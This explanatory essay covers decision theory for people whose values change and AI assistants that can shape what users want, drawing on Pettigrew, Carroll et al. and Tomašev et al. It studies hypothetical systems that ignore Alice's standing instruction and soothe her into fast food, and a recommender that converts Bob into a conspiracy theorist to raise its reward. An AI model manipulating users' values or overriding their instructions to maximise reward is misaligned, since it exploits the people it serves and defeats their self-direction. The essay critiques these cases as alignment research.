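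The first part of this reply is weak, since plenty of businesses charge people both to join and to leave. The second part is better, though it doesn't remove the loss. On day 50, the man with the apple would rather have it and both his pennies, and his earlier self would have agreed. But he can avoid the loss without holding the same preferences all his life. If he practises sophisticated choice and foresees that he will swap back, he can decline to pay for the first exchange.

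### "I'll be glad I did it"

Deborah has decided to have a baby. She has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk, but she will have a different child. She strongly prefers to wait. She also knows that if she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she had that one instead of any other. So she reasons that it must be all right to conceive now.

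Pettigrew reports that the philosopher Elizabeth Harman has asked what makes such reasoning good in some similar cases and bad in others. It seems bad here, but good when someone decides to go for a run because she will be glad she did. Pettigrew thinks the reasoning is mistaken in both cases, because it leaves out what the person wants now and makes the wrong comparison between her future attitudes.

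Suppose Deborah's present self assigns a value of 2 to conceiving now and 8 to waiting. Whichever child she has, her later self will assign 10 to having that child. With equal weights, conceiving now averages 6 and waiting averages 9. Her later values favour neither option, so her present preference decides. She expects to be glad she had the first child because, as that child's mother, she would assign a much lower value to having the second child instead. The rule never uses that lower value, because it belongs to a self who doesn't have the second child.

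A case about taste illustrates this second mistake. A laboratory cafeteria offers two menus. The first begins with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and ends with the sorbet. The second begins with a pill that makes you hate both, though the chocolate slightly less, and ends with the chocolate. If you choose the first, you will wish you had the chocolate instead, whereas if you choose the second, you will be glad you got the chocolate and not the sorbet. The first menu is still obviously better, because you will love what you eat.

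Expected regret is no better a guide. Cheragh is considering writing a novel that meets her present standards. If she writes it, her standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Pettigrew compares her to someone in Bykvist's example who is deciding whether to marry and will prefer whichever option they didn't choose. Since she would regret either choice, Cheragh should ask how she would value her life as a disappointed author and as someone who never wrote the book.

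The rule gives the right answer about Deborah only because Pettigrew supposes that she would value either child equally. If fear for the first child made her love more intense, her later self might value having that child at 18. Conceiving now would then score 10, and waiting would still score 9. But the prospect of a more anxious love doesn't seem to be a good reason to conceive now. Deborah could avoid this result by giving her present self more weight, but her reason for waiting is that the first child would probably face cancer at forty, and that reason doesn't seem to depend on how much weight she gives to each self.

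### When the answer depends on the description

Matthias Hild found another difficulty for rules that average utilities separately from beliefs. In Pettigrew's illustration, Maura and Noni can stay at home, which both rate at 0, or see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a political drama. Maura would rate the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and she is 75 per cent sure it is the biography. Noni's ratings are the reverse, and she is 75 per cent sure it is the drama. Each expects a utility of 1 from going, so both want to go. But their ratings average −1 for each kind of film, so a rule that averages utilities separately would have them stay at home.

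So the answer depends on whether we describe the outing as "seeing *Washington*" or distinguish the two kinds of film. Pettigrew shows that the same thing can happen to one person. In his example, a man is deciding whether to adopt a girl, Sophie, and his values will change as he learns whether she is an introvert. If he describes the outcome simply as adopting Sophie, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he distinguishes an introverted Sophie from an extroverted one, adopting scores 0.

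Pettigrew's solution is to describe the options in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about, so that further detail makes no difference. He accepts that this can override an agreement like Maura and Noni's, since they agree only because they expect different films. The solution is reasonable in theory but very hard to apply. Before deciding about Sophie, the man would have to list everything he might come to care about as her father, which he probably cannot know.

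### Whether a person has to average at all

Pettigrew defends averaging by arguing that a compromise should stay as close as possible to what each self values. Suppose Fernando's compromise assigns a utility of 5 to charity and 5 to his children. If he instead takes a weighted average, giving his present self a weight of 0.4, he gets 5.8 for charity and 6.4 for his children. On a graph with the utility of one option on each axis, this average is closer to both selves' values than the first compromise is. Pettigrew proves that, on the measure of distance he defends, for any compromise that isn't an average, some average is closer to each self's values.

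The argument shows Fernando how to combine his selves' values, but it doesn't show that he should. Someone who gives her present self a weight of 1 and her other selves 0 is also taking a weighted average, and she will choose as the ordinary theory recommends. Burri points out that the part of the theory about rationality therefore can't settle whether Fernando should join the scheme. It requires only that the weights add up to 1. The advice about connectedness and closeness is more specific, but anyone may add further considerations, including the moral one that favours Fernanda's later self. Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts that decision theory can do much better. The calculation helps Fernando somewhat by turning a vague worry into the question of whether his retired self deserves more than 6/11 of the total weight.

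Pettigrew appeals to something like a moral duty when he says that we must give our future selves some weight. A future self whose values were ignored would have a complaint like that of the friends whose tastes the organiser of the walk ignored. This fits Fernando's case fairly well, because he will retire whatever he decides, and his retired self will have to live on the pension that his present self has arranged.

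It fits Aneri's case less well. If she goes into conservation, she will never have a police officer's values, so there will be no police self for her to treat unfairly. If she joins the police, that self will exist but will be satisfied with her choice. Either way, ignoring that self's values wrongs nobody. She may still be curious about a life she would come to love, and may reasonably choose it, but she doesn't owe that choice to a self who will exist only if she joins.

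## An AI assistant told to refuse its user's later requests

Aneri's choice of job affects her later values, but she makes that choice herself. An AI assistant that someone talks to every day can also affect what that person comes to want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food.

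So far, Alice is much like Ruth. She is competent both when she gives the instruction and when she cancels it. She may have reconsidered how she wants to eat, or she may be tired and hungry and about to regret it. A refusal also does her little harm, since she can order the food herself.

Carroll and colleagues then change the story so that developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it ignores her first instruction and supports her fast-food habit. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although this outcome would once have horrified her. Unlike Ruth's friends, who only had to decide which Ruth to listen to, this assistant helps to shape what the later Alice will be like.

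### A model in which the user can change

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. The standard mathematical model has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function, which gives every step a number and stays the same throughout. The system looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward.

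Carroll and colleagues let it change. They add the user's cognitive state, written θ (theta), which covers everything that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and each action can change both the outside world and θ. The total reward is then:

Σt Rθ(st, at, st+1)

- st is the situation at step t, at is the action the assistant takes, and st+1 is the situation that follows.
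- Rθ is the reward function of a user in cognitive state θ.
- Σt means "add up over all the steps".

The formula doesn't specify which θ to use at each step. An order of chips might score −5 for the Alice who gave the first instruction and 5 for the later Alice who wants that instruction cancelled, so someone has to choose which score goes into the sum. The model also covers changes in belief, because θ includes beliefs. If a blood test shows that Alice can safely eat what she likes, her θ changes, but her earlier and later selves don't disagree about values.

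In another of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, but seeing them once will turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. The original Bob scores the first showing −100, and the new Bob scores each later one 100, so the total is 0 after two showings and 100 after three. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each step will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

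Bob's original self wants the system never to show him conspiracy material, even if he came to like it, while his conspiracy-theorist self wants the system always to show it, even if he lost interest. No policy is best by both selves' standards. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.

Most readers will side with the original Bob, but the reason isn't in the numbers, which could also describe a man who hates running until a coach gets him started, and then loves it. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable, so the structure alone may not be enough to identify the right answer. Swapping the young socialist for a young conservative had a similar effect.

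To say that the assistant has influenced Alice, we also need to know how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare what happens under a given policy with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. They admit that it can be hard to say what counts as doing nothing in practice. After years of planning her meals with an assistant, Alice would also be affected if it suddenly stopped responding.

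### Eight objectives

The paper compares eight ways to decide which θ should count. The first three rely on the user's own judgement at different times, and the others try to limit the assistant's influence or avoid relying on any one self.

| Objective | What the assistant tries to achieve | Whose view it favours | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The most satisfaction at each step, as the user judges it then | Each self in turn | It often pays to make the user easier to please, as with Bob |
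| Final reward | The best whole history, as the user judges it at the end | The last self | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the assistant has a free hand to change her |
| Initial reward | The best whole history, as the user judges it at the start | The first self | It can lock in old values, change her anyway, or leave her miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The best history, as she would have judged each step if the assistant had done nothing | The selves she would have become without the assistant | It gives up on helping her values improve further, and can still change them for the worse |
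| Constrained real-time reward | The most satisfaction at each step, but without altering how her values would have developed | Each self in turn, as she would have been without the assistant | It rules out good influence too, and often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The most satisfaction at the next step alone | The present self | It can favour clickbait, and makes the assistant less capable |
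| Privileged reward | The best history by one standard that someone has picked as correct | Whichever self, actual or ideal, the designers pick | Someone has to pick, and pursuing the standard can still turn her against it |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every self she could become rates at least as highly as inaction, and that nothing else acceptable to them all improves on for one self without costing another | Every possible self, each with a veto | Often only inaction passes |

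An assistant with the initial-reward objective can still change a person, even though it judges everything by Alice's first values and so gains nothing by giving her different ones. Carroll and colleagues show this by adapting Parfit's example of a lost ambition. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, and he needs encouragement to start. If he becomes one, he will hate it. An assistant that follows his first wish will push him into becoming a poet and keep him there, although he then scores every day of it at −10. The assistant turns him against poetry without aiming to, because being a poet has that effect on him.

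The same objective can preserve values that the user would have been glad to lose. In the paper's hypothetical example, Charlie talks to a therapy chatbot that learned what he wanted when he still approved of some unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those habits, though he might otherwise have come to question them.

Another idea is to have the system plan fewer steps ahead. A system that plans only two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, and it can't learn forms of influence that take many steps. But it also misses delayed harms. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes people trust the recommendations less later, so a system that considers only immediate clicks will keep offering it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored planning over longer periods.

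Their own proposal, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), allows influence as long as every self the user could become agrees that it is at least as good as having no assistant. This is attractive for cases like teaching a child to read. But the rule also gives a veto to selves who would exist only if the assistant created them. Bob the conspiracy theorist can block a policy even though he will never exist if the system leaves the original Bob alone. We saw that Aneri owes little to a police-officer self she may never become, and it is hard to see why Bob should owe more to a self that someone else would have to talk him into becoming.

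Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either tend to cause undesirable influence or are too cautious to be much use, so the problem may have no straightforward solution. Designers have to choose between offering only clearly beneficial help, which may be very little, and making contestable judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to treat changing selves.

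### Three ways to treat Alice

We can invent scores to see how much the choice of policy depends on which Alice's judgment we use. The assistant can keep to her first instruction, follow each request as it comes, or persuade her to enjoy unhealthy food. Early Alice scores all three policies in advance. Each policy then produces a somewhat different later Alice, who scores the life she has.

| Policy | Early Alice | The later Alice it produces | Average with equal weights |
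|---|---|---|---|
| Hold to the first instruction | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Follow each request | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Persuade her to enjoy unhealthy food | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |

The assistant should hold firm if it goes by early Alice's scores, and persuade her if it goes by the later scores. Pettigrew proposes that a person take a weighted average when making their own choices. If the assistant does the same and gives both sets of scores equal weight, it should follow her requests.

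The compromise wins only within a narrow range. If early Alice's weight is w and the later Alice's is 1 − w, the scores are:

- Hold firm: 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w
- Follow requests: 5w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 2w
- Persuade: w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 9w

Following her requests is best only if w is between 3/7 and 4/7 (roughly 0.43 to 0.57). The assistant should hold firm if w is above that range and persuade her if it is below.

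The assistant also partly controls the scores. Suppose it learns to make the persuaded Alice love her burgers even more, so that she scores her life at 12 instead of 10. With equal weights, persuasion now averages 6.5 and wins, even though early Alice's opinion and the weights haven't changed. When Fernando averages the values of his present and retired selves, he has to take his retired self's values as he expects to find them, but a persuasive assistant can change the result of such an average by changing one self's values.

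Besides the three policies, the assistant might find a healthier burger that early and later Alice would both score at 7, so that it averages 7 whatever the weights. That beats everything in the table if early Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 4/5, a range more than three times as wide as the one for following her requests. Outside that range, the best choice still depends on whose wish has more authority. Carers do much the same when they offer mock meat to a former vegetarian. Such an option is worth looking for first, though Alice may reply that she wants an ordinary burger.

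### Approval that the assistant produced

The persuaded Alice would sincerely thank her assistant, and her thanks seem decisive under one well-known test. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options, should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, finds the test easy to apply when people already know what they want. Luke means to take his heart medicine but forgets, and he is glad of his doctor's text reminders. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and gruesome pictures on the packet help him quit. If Alice's request for fast food is only a craving, she is like Ted, and she will approve of the assistant's refusal both beforehand and afterwards. Many people might want that kind of help. In Sunstein's online survey of about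 200 people, 70 per cent agreed that they had an issue with self-control.

Mary's case is harder because she prefers whichever health insurance plan she gets by default, whether it is cheap and basic or expensive and generous. She has no interest in switching. Since she will approve either way, we can't use her approval to choose the default. Sunstein thinks we then have to ask directly which plan would be better for her, or find out what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. He adds that the test still rules out nudges whose results people dislike.

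A persuasive assistant may remove even that limit. The test can exclude only results that people dislike afterwards, and a good enough persuader ensures that they dislike none. Sunstein himself mentions the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother, but he still considers people's later approval relevant.

In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), the philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein conclude that the test is indeterminate for choices about experiences that transform what people value, because people might be happy whichever way they went. They think looking at people's welfare may settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether we can compare such different lives.

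Requiring the person's approval beforehand as well as afterwards would protect early Alice, who scores persuasion at 1. But *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes a case that meets both requirements and still looks wrong. A man without children values becoming a parent at 128 and staying childless at 120. If he adopts, he will value his life as a parent at only 12, and the childless alternative at 8. He approves of adopting both before and after he does it, yet he has exchanged a life he would have valued at 120 for one he values at 12.

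Pettigrew proposes asking at both times, but using a weighted average of the person's values instead of his values at that moment. If the man gives his present self three quarters of the weight, adopting scores (3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 99. Staying childless scores 120, so nobody should nudge him to adopt.

The same method gives a more worrying result when the later self is enthusiastic. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a man assigns a value of 12 to staying childless and 8 to parenthood, but would assign 128 to parenthood if he adopted. With the same weights, adopting scores 38 and staying childless 12, so a government may nudge him towards a life he doesn't now want. Pettigrew accepts this. In Alice's original case, those weights give persuasion only 3.25 and following her requests 5.5. But persuasion would pass the test if it changed her values enough. If the assistant could make her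 adore fast food, valuing it at 40, persuasion would score 10.75 and beat both alternatives.

Pettigrew can answer that Alice may give very little weight to a self whose values seem alien to her. But he doesn't require her to, and he admits that many people have never decided how much weight to give their future selves. If Alice hasn't decided, an assistant would have to guess her weights, and its guess would be hard to trust if developers had trained it to maximise her later satisfaction.

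The persuaded Alice's approval is sincere, like that of the man who came to love the child his government had manipulated him into adopting. But it is poor evidence that persuasion was better for her, because she would have thanked the assistant just as warmly if it had talked her into loving salad. We can learn more by asking how the assistant changed her mind. If it told her truthfully that her test results were normal, her first instruction may no longer have a purpose. If it played down a real danger, her later contentment rests partly on a mistake. It would also help to know whether she would still feel the same after a month without the assistant, and whether the persuasion would have worked if she had known its aim.

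Some influence clearly benefits people, and Alice asked for it in her first instruction. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Few people would object to that, provided the system argued honestly. But it also means that a machine can shift fairly deep beliefs in one conversation, and Alice's assistant may talk to her every day.

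### Telling a change of values from noise

An assistant that tries to respect changes in Alice's values first has to notice them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied how steady people's moral choices are over a few days. They asked participants to choose which of two imaginary patients should get the one available kidney. The patients' descriptions differed in eight ways, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, and how much each patient used to drink.

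Each session contained 60 such choices. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the order and layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which were up to three days apart. They changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs.

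Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then grouped participants by how steady their answers and their models were. One kind of AI model made errors 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people who were unsteady in both ways than for the 147 who were steady in both. A language model trained on everyone's answers together had a gap of only 5 points, but made more errors for every group.

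Careless answers are also hard to predict, so this gap doesn't show that the unsteady group's values had changed. Tests across sessions are more suggestive of change. The researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, and in three of four such tests, predictions for the unsteady group got worse as more choices went by. Constant carelessness wouldn't produce that pattern, though growing boredom might.

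Participants whose answers were steadier also tended to rely on fewer facts about the patients over time. They may have been working out what they cared about, in which case an AI system should learn from their later answers. Or they may have been tired and trying to finish quickly, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues think that researchers can't tell which explanation is right by looking only at people's choices, and need to ask them for their reasons.

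The study covered days rather than years and used hypothetical choices, so we can learn little from it about how often people change as Ruth did. Its lesson about evidence still applies to Alice. If she orders fast food on six evenings out of ten, her assistant can't tell from the orders whether she has changed her mind about her health or has had a bad fortnight at work, but it can ask her, preferably when she isn't hungry.

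### Assistants anchored to old values

If the assistant is too slow to accept that Alice has changed, it may also slow the change itself. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, studied this possibility with equations and simulations. In their basic set-up, each of 1,000 simulated people has a personal assistant. A person's values are a point in a space with 60 dimensions, and the assistant keeps its own estimate of where that point is. At each step, the assistant updates its estimate:

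M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

- M(t) is the assistant's estimate of the person's values at step t.
- V(t) is the person's actual values at that step.
- λ (lambda) is how fast the assistant learns, from 0 (never) to 1 (at once).

The person's values also change. Friends pull them towards the friends' own values, experience pulls them towards whatever suits current conditions, and the assistant pulls them back towards its estimate. Tomašev and colleagues call the strength of the assistant's pull α (alpha), or alignment strength, but acknowledge that "influence" might be a better word.

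When conditions drift at a steady speed and we leave out friends and random variation, the person trails behind by a fixed distance:

lag = v(α + λ) / (λw)

Here v is how far conditions move at each step, and w is how strongly the person learns from experience. In the default settings, α and λ are both 0.1 and w is 0.05, so the person lags 40 steps behind. With no pull from the assistant, the lag would be 20 steps. If the assistant pulls just as hard but learns five times as fast, its estimate is more up to date and the lag falls to 24 steps.

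In the simulations, sudden changes can do more lasting damage. After a large shock, people whose assistants had little influence on them soon recovered, while those whose assistants had a strong influence stayed stuck with values that no longer suited their circumstances. They kept using their assistants because the assistants still agreed with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery would make it harder to escape, since people would be slower to notice that the assistant's picture of them was out of date.

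The proposed remedy is to weaken the assistant's influence whenever a person's values fit current conditions poorly, and to make the assistant learn faster at the same time. In the simulations, this lets people's values catch up with conditions. But the assistant would have to identify which values suit current conditions, and people often disagree about that.

In the model, fitting the environment is also good for people by assumption, so any lag counts as a loss. Suppose Alice moves to a street full of burger bars and all her new friends eat there. In the model, an assistant that holds her to her old diet keeps her maladapted, though she might say it is doing exactly what she asked. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that fitting in is always right, and they note that resisting social change is sometimes a moral duty. Their results come from invented people, so they show how an outdated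 picture of someone's values could hold that person back, but not how often it does.

### The values behind a preference

So far, the question has been which of Alice's preferences the assistant should satisfy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general assistant shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences. In this view, people form preferences from their values and reasons, often at the moment of choosing, and under the influence of people around them, rather than having a fixed list for a machine to discover. Preferences also change as people learn, reflect, adapt to what is available, or deliberately take up a new way of life.

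One could try to keep a fixed target by aiming at what Alice would want if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this works when she is only learning, as with her blood test, but fails when her values change, because the new values needn't be better informed than the old. Aiming at her current preferences instead gives the assistant a reason to alter them. Averaging over her life raises the problem of how to weight her preferences at different times. They add, citing Korsgaard, that averaging also ignores the practical unity that makes her one person.

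They propose that developers start from the assistant's role and hold it to the standards of a good assistant, much as we hold doctors to the standards of good medicine. On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and doesn't carry a preference over from one setting to another without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. It recognises that someone's values can take priority over an immediate request, but it lets those values grow and doesn't manipulate or restrict them.

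This rules out the soothing assistant, whatever the later Alice thinks of it. An assistant that manipulates its user is a bad assistant, just as a doctor who lies to patients is a bad doctor even if they feel better. But the ideal doesn't settle what to do about her earlier order. If her health is what she really values, it may take priority over her later request. If she has come to value a more relaxed life, the assistant should leave her free to live that way. A good human assistant would probably say, "You asked me to stop you doing this. Do you still want me to?" and act on a clear answer.

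Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and want designers to manage how AI systems shape what people come to want. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and broad values, and they hold that all of these change over time. This distinction is useful in Alice's case, because a craving for chips can pass without changing her wish to be healthy, while a change in how she sees herself may affect what she eats at many meals. Kanwal and Tran would allow a system to influence her if, among other conditions, she endorses the direction of change on reflection and the system doesn't manipulate her. But if the assistant has also influenced how she reflects, her endorsement has the same weakness as her thanks after being persuaded. Protecting her therefore depends mostly on the condition against manipulation, and designers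 need to be able to check that it is met without relying on what she thinks afterwards.

### Rules and memory in practice

A developer could give an assistant the rule that a user's latest instruction always replaces earlier ones. This works when someone asks for a table and then decides on a chart. But it would make Alice's first instruction useless, because she meant it to apply even if she later asked for something else. A rule that earlier instructions always take priority would be worse, because one sentence typed in January could bind her all year.

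Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave, generally favours cultivating good values and judgement over strict rules and decision procedures. Judgement helps in Alice's case because the right response depends on things a simple rule would leave out, such as whether she has reconsidered or is just hungry. But people who want to bind themselves need to know that the arrangement will hold, and Alice can't be sure how an assistant will use its judgement at eleven at night. Vooruit raised a similar concern about euthanasia declarations that a later show of resistance could stop.

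Tomašev and colleagues expect assistants with memory to keep adjusting their picture of a user from past conversations. If an assistant did this with their formula, each update would shrink the share of the original record by the same proportion. With λ at 0.1, that share would be about 35 per cent after ten updates and under 10 per cent after 22. This is a reasonable way to track whether Alice likes spicy food, but it stores instructions poorly, because three weeks of the daily fast-food orders she was worried about would almost erase her request to refuse them.

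An assistant therefore needs to distinguish what Alice tends to choose from what she has asked it to do. Her instruction should include its date, her reason for it, and what would cancel it. She might write that it applies until her next blood test, and that if she asks for fast food in the evening, the assistant should remind her why she wanted to stop and ask her again in the morning. She misses one fast-food meal, but the craving has time to pass. If she asks again at breakfast, she has probably changed her mind, and the assistant should do as she says.

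Alice shouldn't be able to make the instruction permanent. It has authority only because it expresses her power to run her own life, and Munby refused to enforce irrevocable directives for the same reason. Unlike a patient, though, Alice can always walk to the shop, so the assistant can safely resist a little when she asks for chips. That resistance would be much harder to defend if the assistant also controlled her money or her front door.

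### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

A patient who has lost capacity can't answer the question in the morning, so some people hope to use software to answer on the patient's behalf. A patient preference predictor estimates which treatment someone would choose. One way to build it is to train a language model on what the patient wrote while competent. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked with Keswani and colleagues on the kidney study, has founded a company called Patient Preference Predictors.

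Such a tool could help when a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, particularly if relatives would otherwise be guessing. But it can't predict a person's choice more reliably than the person makes it. If someone would answer the same question differently one time in six, as some participants did about the kidneys, there is no single answer to predict. It would be better for the tool to report that uncertainty than to give one recommendation.

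The writing used to train the tool also determines which of a person's selves its predictions reflect. Suppose Ruth wrote a long blog about animal rights in her thirties and sent only short messages in her fifties. A model trained on all of it may predict that she would refuse a medicine containing gelatine because her younger self wrote more, even though nobody decided that her younger self should count for more. The designers could give recent writing more weight, but they would then be deciding how much each self counts.

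Even an accurate prediction of what a patient would choose is not the patient's own decision. Dworkin denied that relatives could exercise a patient's autonomy by working out what would suit his character, and the same objection applies to software. The Dutch rules likewise let a doctor use other evidence to interpret a written request, but not to replace one. A prediction is therefore further evidence of what a patient used to value, which a doctor or judge can weigh against what the patient does and says now.

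Mrs W's case shows why they would need to. A model trained on decades of her letters to other Jehovah's Witnesses would probably have predicted with great confidence that she would refuse blood. The prediction might have been right about the woman who wrote the letters, but the judge would still have had to decide how much it should count against her telling a doctor, that afternoon, that she would have the blood if it was clean.
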